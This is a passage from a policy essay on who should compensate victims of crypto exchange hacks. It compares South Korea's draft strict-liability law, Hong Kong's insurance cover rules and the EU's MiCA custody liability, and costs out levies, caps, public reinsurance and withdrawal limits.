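The law also doesn't specify when an exchange has to compensate customers or how much it owes them (홍, 2026, *디지털자산법 표류에…가상자산 해킹, 배상 기준이 없다*). Customers can sue under the Civil Code, but they have to show that the exchange was responsible, and they recover money only if it can pay. The exchange Upbit lost about 44.5 billion won (roughly $32 million) in November 2025 and chose to repay its users from its own assets. In September 2026, somebody moved assets belonging to users of the D'Cent wallet app without their permission. By early November, the app's maker had not announced the size of the loss or a plan to compensate them.

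The Upbit theft led the government to consider holding crypto firms to the no-fault rules that banks already face, according to The Korea Times (2025). On 24 November 2026 the Financial Services Commission (FSC) published a draft law that would make crypto firms strictly liable for users' losses from hacks and system failures. 유 and 김 (2026) report in *디지털자산업자, 해킹 피해 과실 없어도 배상…금융사 수준 규제* that users may still have to bear some of the loss if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence, or if the firm's terms provide for it. BeInCrypto compares this kind of liability to the rules for motor accidents.

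The exception for the firm's terms could undo much of the rule if exchanges can decide what those terms say. The draft's capital requirement is another weakness. A firm that trades or holds all kinds of crypto would need 2 billion won of capital, according to *디지털자산 거래소, 해킹·전산장애땐 과실 없어도 배상* (한 and 임, 2026), which is less than 5% of what Upbit lost. Strict liability gives customers a better claim, but the required cover would have to grow with the liability for the plan to work like motor insurance.

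The draft also allows fines of up to 10% of revenue for firms that cause an incident by breaking security rules. An industry source told 한 and 임 that this was excessive on top of strict liability. The combination seems reasonable, because a firm that followed the rules would owe compensation but no fine.

Parliament still has to pass the law, and Lee (2026), in *Korea's crypto exchanges face ownership shake-up under new Digital Asset Basic Act*, counts more than a dozen competing bills. The law would take effect a year after promulgation and leave many details to later decrees, according to 윤 (2026), in *[디지털자산법 윤곽] 핵심 쟁점 시행령 넘겨⋯지분 제한·코인 발행 불확실성 여전*. Customers are therefore unlikely to benefit before the end of 2027.

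### Hong Kong: cover for at least half

Hong Kong requires far more. Under guidelines that the SFC, its securities regulator, issued in June 2023, a licensed trading platform must arrange cover for 50% of customers' crypto in cold storage and 100% of the rest. The same $1 billion exchange would need:

$800 million × 0.5 + $200 million × 1 = $600 million

Even if it kept everything offline, it would need $500 million.

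The cover must pay for losses from hacking, theft, fraud and default by the platform, whether or not the platform was grossly negligent. Private crime policies often exclude losses from poor key management, so a platform that relied on one might have to cover those losses another way. A platform can provide the cover through insurance, a bank guarantee, its own money or crypto set aside on trust, or a combination of these. Any crypto it sets aside must be the same kind that customers hold, so the cover rises in value along with what customers are owed. Platforms must check every day that they still have enough cover.

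The guidelines allow a platform to use a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A platform can therefore comply without any outsider taking on the risk.

The guidelines cover trading platforms. A government bill, described in CoinLab's *Hong Kong tables bill to license crypto custodians, advisers* (2026), would also license separate custodians. 信報財經新聞's *虛擬資產丨許正宇動議二讀條例草案 交易等須獲證監發牌* reports that the financial services secretary moved the bill's second reading in early December, without giving a start date. The SFC would set the detailed requirements later, so the bill itself doesn't guarantee custodians' customers the same level of cover.

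### The EU: liability without compulsory cover

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) concentrates on custodians' obligations. Article 75 makes a custodian liable when customers lose crypto, or the means of access to it, in an incident attributable to the custodian. This avoids the argument over whether a stolen coin counts as damaged property. The article also requires a custodian to keep customers' assets legally separate from its own, so that its creditors can't take them.

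The custodian escapes liability if it shows that the incident, such as a fault in a blockchain it doesn't control, happened independently of its service or operations. Liability is less clear when hackers steal keys from a custodian with good security. CMS's *Safeguarding the digital vault* says that custodians are liable in principle but can avoid liability by proving that their precautions were reasonable. The legal text looks stricter, because a theft from a custodian's own systems is hardly independent of its operations, however careful the custodian was.

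The custodian is liable only up to the coin's market value at the time of the loss, so the payment won't reflect any later rise in price. Article 75 doesn't require custodians to insure this liability, so a customer with a valid claim may still go unpaid if the custodian doesn't have the money.

### What would a levy cost?

Instead of insuring each firm separately, a government could charge a small levy on crypto holdings and pay victims from a common fund. Suppose thieves take $6.3 billion, about what Binance lost, once every ten years. On average that costs:

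$6.3 billion ÷ 10 = $630 million a year

Spread over a market worth $2.5 trillion, this is:

$630 million ÷ $2.5 trillion ≈ 0.025% a year

Someone with $10,000 in crypto would pay about $2.50, before administrative costs. CoinLab valued the market lower in late November, at $1.96 trillion, which would raise the rate to 0.032%. But if the price of stolen coins fell with the rest of the market, the dollar losses from theft would fall too, and the rate would hardly change.

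The levy depends much more on how often thefts happen and who pays. The lower row assumes that custodians hold a fifth of the market, purely for illustration.

| Who pays | One theft in 10 years | One in 5 years | One in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All holders ($2.5 trillion) | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Custodians' customers ($500 billion) | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.63% |

The lower row is the realistic one, because nobody can collect a levy from bitcoin in a private wallet without the owner's cooperation, and the owner would reasonably object to paying for thefts from exchanges. Assuming one theft in ten years also understates total losses. Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion in losses for 2025. If the fund covered all of that, custodians' customers would pay nearly 0.7%.

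Even at 0.7%, the charge might be bearable for someone who would otherwise risk losing everything. The bigger difficulty is timing. A fund that collected $630 million a year would take ten years to save $6.3 billion, ignoring interest. If the chance of a theft that size is 10% each year, the chance of at least one before the fund is full is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

More often than not, the fund would have to borrow, or pay victims only part of what they had lost.

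### Would compulsory cover make exchanges safer?

The best reason for compulsory cover is to help customers of financially weak exchanges. Binance and Upbit repaid their users without an insurer because they could afford to and wanted to keep them as customers. A smaller exchange might be unable to pay, and its customers wouldn't find out until after the theft. Compulsory cover with a right to claim directly from the insurer would let them claim at once, leaving the insurer to dispute fault with the exchange.

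Compulsory cover would also give insurers more power to demand better security, because an exchange that needs a policy to keep its licence can't go without one. An insurer may judge security better than a regulator, because it loses its own money if it is wrong.

This benefit conflicts with how existing laws deal with scarce insurance. South Korea accepts reserves, and Hong Kong accepts a platform's own money or a captive insurer. Those options let an exchange comply when it can't find a policy, but then no outside insurer has money at stake in its security. A legislature could require a small part of the cover, perhaps a tenth, to come from an independent insurer. That might be enough to get the insurer to inspect the exchange properly.

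### Too little capacity and no one to pursue

Insurers can't provide nearly as much cover as full compulsory insurance would require. If custodians held $500 billion, applying Hong Kong's rule worldwide would require at least $250 billion of cover, more than 80 times Yirifi's rough estimate of the market's total capacity. South Korea's rule would require about $5 billion if every firm kept 80% of its assets offline, which also exceeds the estimate.

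A law that created thousands of new customers would attract some insurers and so increase the amount of cover available. But premiums alone may not attract enough insurers, because a few very large thefts cause most of the losses and one group of hackers is behind many of those thefts.

Insurers are also unlikely to recover their payouts from state-backed thieves, so premiums would have to cover nearly the whole cost of the largest thefts.

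Some would argue, persuasively for the largest losses, that insurance is the wrong answer to a hostile state, just as nobody expects a shop to insure itself against an invasion. But that is no reason to let an exchange run without cover for the many smaller thefts and mistakes that insurers could afford to pay for.

### Who would subsidise whom?

A flat levy makes careful exchanges pay for the risks that reckless ones take. Suppose one exchange has a 1% chance of a $1 billion theft each year and another of the same size has a 5% chance. A flat levy that covers their expected losses would charge each $30 million, three times the careful exchange's own expected loss of $10 million. Careful exchanges couldn't refuse to pay the levy the way they can refuse an overpriced insurance policy.

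Motor insurance has cross-subsidies too, but insurers reduce them by charging bad drivers more. A crypto fund could base its charges on how much an exchange keeps in hot wallets, how quickly it can stop withdrawals, and its past losses. These measures are crude, and an exchange with excellent scores could still lose money to a new kind of attack, but they would probably be fairer than a flat rate.

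Exchanges might avoid the cost by moving abroad. In South Korea, industry critics have called the draft law "Galapagos regulation", meaning rules developed in isolation from the rest of the world. Strict liability isn't that unusual, since South Korean banks already face something similar and MiCA comes fairly close. But customers can open an account with a foreign exchange in minutes, whereas drivers can't avoid the public roads, where insurance is compulsory.

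Banks are crypto's closest equivalent to public roads, where governments can enforce motor insurance. South Korean exchanges must keep customers' won at a bank, and a government could forbid banks from sending money to uninsured exchanges. People who already own crypto could still send it to a foreign exchange. Those who did would mostly be experienced traders, while first-time bitcoin buyers would probably use a local exchange and be protected. The rule seems worth having even if it misses those traders, provided that the fund doesn't later pay for their losses as well.

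### Does choosing the risk matter?

There is a moral argument for strict liability when a machine takes over a job that used to need human care. A taxi company is liable for its driver's carelessness. If it replaces the driver with software, there is no driver to be careless, so under a pure fault rule the company could avoid that liability as well as the driver's wage, even though cyclists face the same danger as before. The argument is that the company chose the machine and profits from it, so it should pay when the machine does something that would have been careless in a person.

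This argument supports liability only for behaviour that would count as careless in a human. Making the company pay for every crash needs a further reason, such as the lower cost of applying a simpler rule.

An exchange that automates its withdrawals is in much the same position as the taxi company. If a clerk carelessly sent a customer's coins to a stranger, the exchange would have to answer for it, and it shouldn't be better off because a program sent them. The customer's choice of exchange doesn't excuse the mistake, just as a passenger's choice of taxi doesn't excuse bad driving. Customers can compare fees and read reviews, but they haven't really accepted the risk that the system approving withdrawals will fail, because they can't inspect it.

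The argument is much weaker for someone who is paid to take the risk. Suppose a smart contract offers 20% a year when a safe account pays 4%. If p is the yearly chance of losing the whole deposit, the two are worth the same on average when:

(1 − p) × 1.20 = 1.04

which makes p about 13%. A saver who takes the 20% has arguably collected the price of a serious risk already. If a common fund repaid the deposit whenever the contract failed, the saver would keep the high returns in good years and pass the losses to everybody else.

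A smart contract that nobody runs raises a further problem. The saver, rather than a company, has delegated care of the money to a program, so the argument for making the delegator pay would make the victim pay. If a business runs the contract and collects fees from it, the same argument supports making the business pay.

Choice can also affect how much compensation people receive without determining whether they receive any. A customer who knowingly picked a risky exchange might reasonably bear the first 10% of a loss. Making that customer bear all of it would be like denying compensation to an injured passenger because they chose a cheap taxi.

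### Reserves, caps and a public backstop

Reserve rules are the easiest alternative to introduce, because they don't depend on insurers. They are also expensive, because each firm has to set aside enough to cover its own losses. If our $1 billion exchange held the full $600 million itself, and the money earned three percentage points less than it could have elsewhere, the rule would cost $18 million a year, or 1.8% of customers' assets. The shared levy was 0.13% for custodians' customers, assuming one large theft in ten years. The comparison is rough, because the reserve provides more money and is fully funded from the start, but it shows why firms would rather share the risk.

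Capped guarantees would cost less and still protect most people. Take an exchange with a million customers, of whom 900,000 have $1,000 each and 100,000 have $50,000 each. Together they have $5.9 billion. A guarantee of up to $10,000 per person would need:

900,000 × $1,000 + 100,000 × $10,000 = $1.9 billion

With a cap on payouts, nine in ten customers would get everything back, for less than a third of the cost of covering everyone in full. Richer customers could buy extra cover or spread their money between exchanges. A cap only works if a firm knows who its customers are, so it wouldn't work for a smart contract, where one person can open a hundred wallets and claim up to the cap on each.

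Under public reinsurance, private insurers would cover the industry's losses up to a limit, and the government would pay for losses above it, which would come from the largest thefts. Britain and the United States have both backed terrorism insurance with public money, which has the same problem of rare, deliberate and enormous losses. If insurers paid the first $1 billion of a $6.3 billion theft, the government would pay $5.3 billion. It could recover this from the industry over ten years at 5% interest by collecting about $690 million a year, or 0.14% of $500 billion in custody.

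That solves the timing problem, but it exposes taxpayers who have never owned crypto to the losses. The industry could quite likely shrink after the theft, and then the government might never get its money back. It is also unclear which government should back an exchange with customers worldwide. Each would prefer to protect only its own residents, which would at least limit the cost.

### Slowing the transfers down

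All these schemes decide who pays after a theft. A limit on how fast coins can leave makes the theft smaller. Roughly:

largest loss = withdrawal limit per hour × hours until someone stops it

With a limit of $100 million an hour and a response within 30 minutes, thieves would get $50 million. An insurer could cover that loss, but not one of $6.3 billion. The calculation holds only if the limit is set somewhere the thieves can't change it.

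An hourly limit on withdrawals would also delay honest customers. Binance's customers withdrew a net $4.7 billion in the days after its withdrawals reopened, which would have taken about two days at $100 million an hour. During a panic, people who urgently needed their money would have to wait while prices fell. An exchange could spare most customers this wait by delaying only large withdrawals.

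The SFC's guidelines require Hong Kong platforms to have clear processes for hourly or daily limits and for deciding when to suspend unusual withdrawals. Platforms must also generally send crypto only to addresses they have confirmed as the customer's, which should make a false withdrawal harder.

South Korean law forbids exchanges to block withdrawals without good reason. The FSC's *New Enforcement Decree on the Protection of Virtual Asset Users* (2024) lists grounds such as network errors, maintenance and official orders, but not suspicion of hacking. After the Binance theft, the FSC decided to assure exchanges that it would not penalise them for stopping transfers on suspicion, according to Basis Desk's *South Korea FSC Shields Exchanges Freezing Funds on Hacks* (2026). This change is sensible and easy to make, since an exchange that fears a fine for stopping transfers too early may well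 wait too long.

Delays also give fraud victims a chance to recover their money. Since 1 October 2026, South Korean exchanges have had to follow the same procedures as banks for suspending payments and refunding victims of telecommunications fraud (EconoTimes, *South Korea Extends Fraud Recovery Rules to Virtual-Asset Exchanges*, 2026). A refund is possible only while the money is still on the exchange, so a longer delay makes one more likely.

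Smart contracts can have withdrawal limits too, if the developers write them in before launch. A lending program like Aave would need exceptions, because it has to sell borrowers' collateral quickly when prices fall. But for a program that mainly stores deposits, a limit would protect savers even if the program had no licence or insurer and there was no one to sue.
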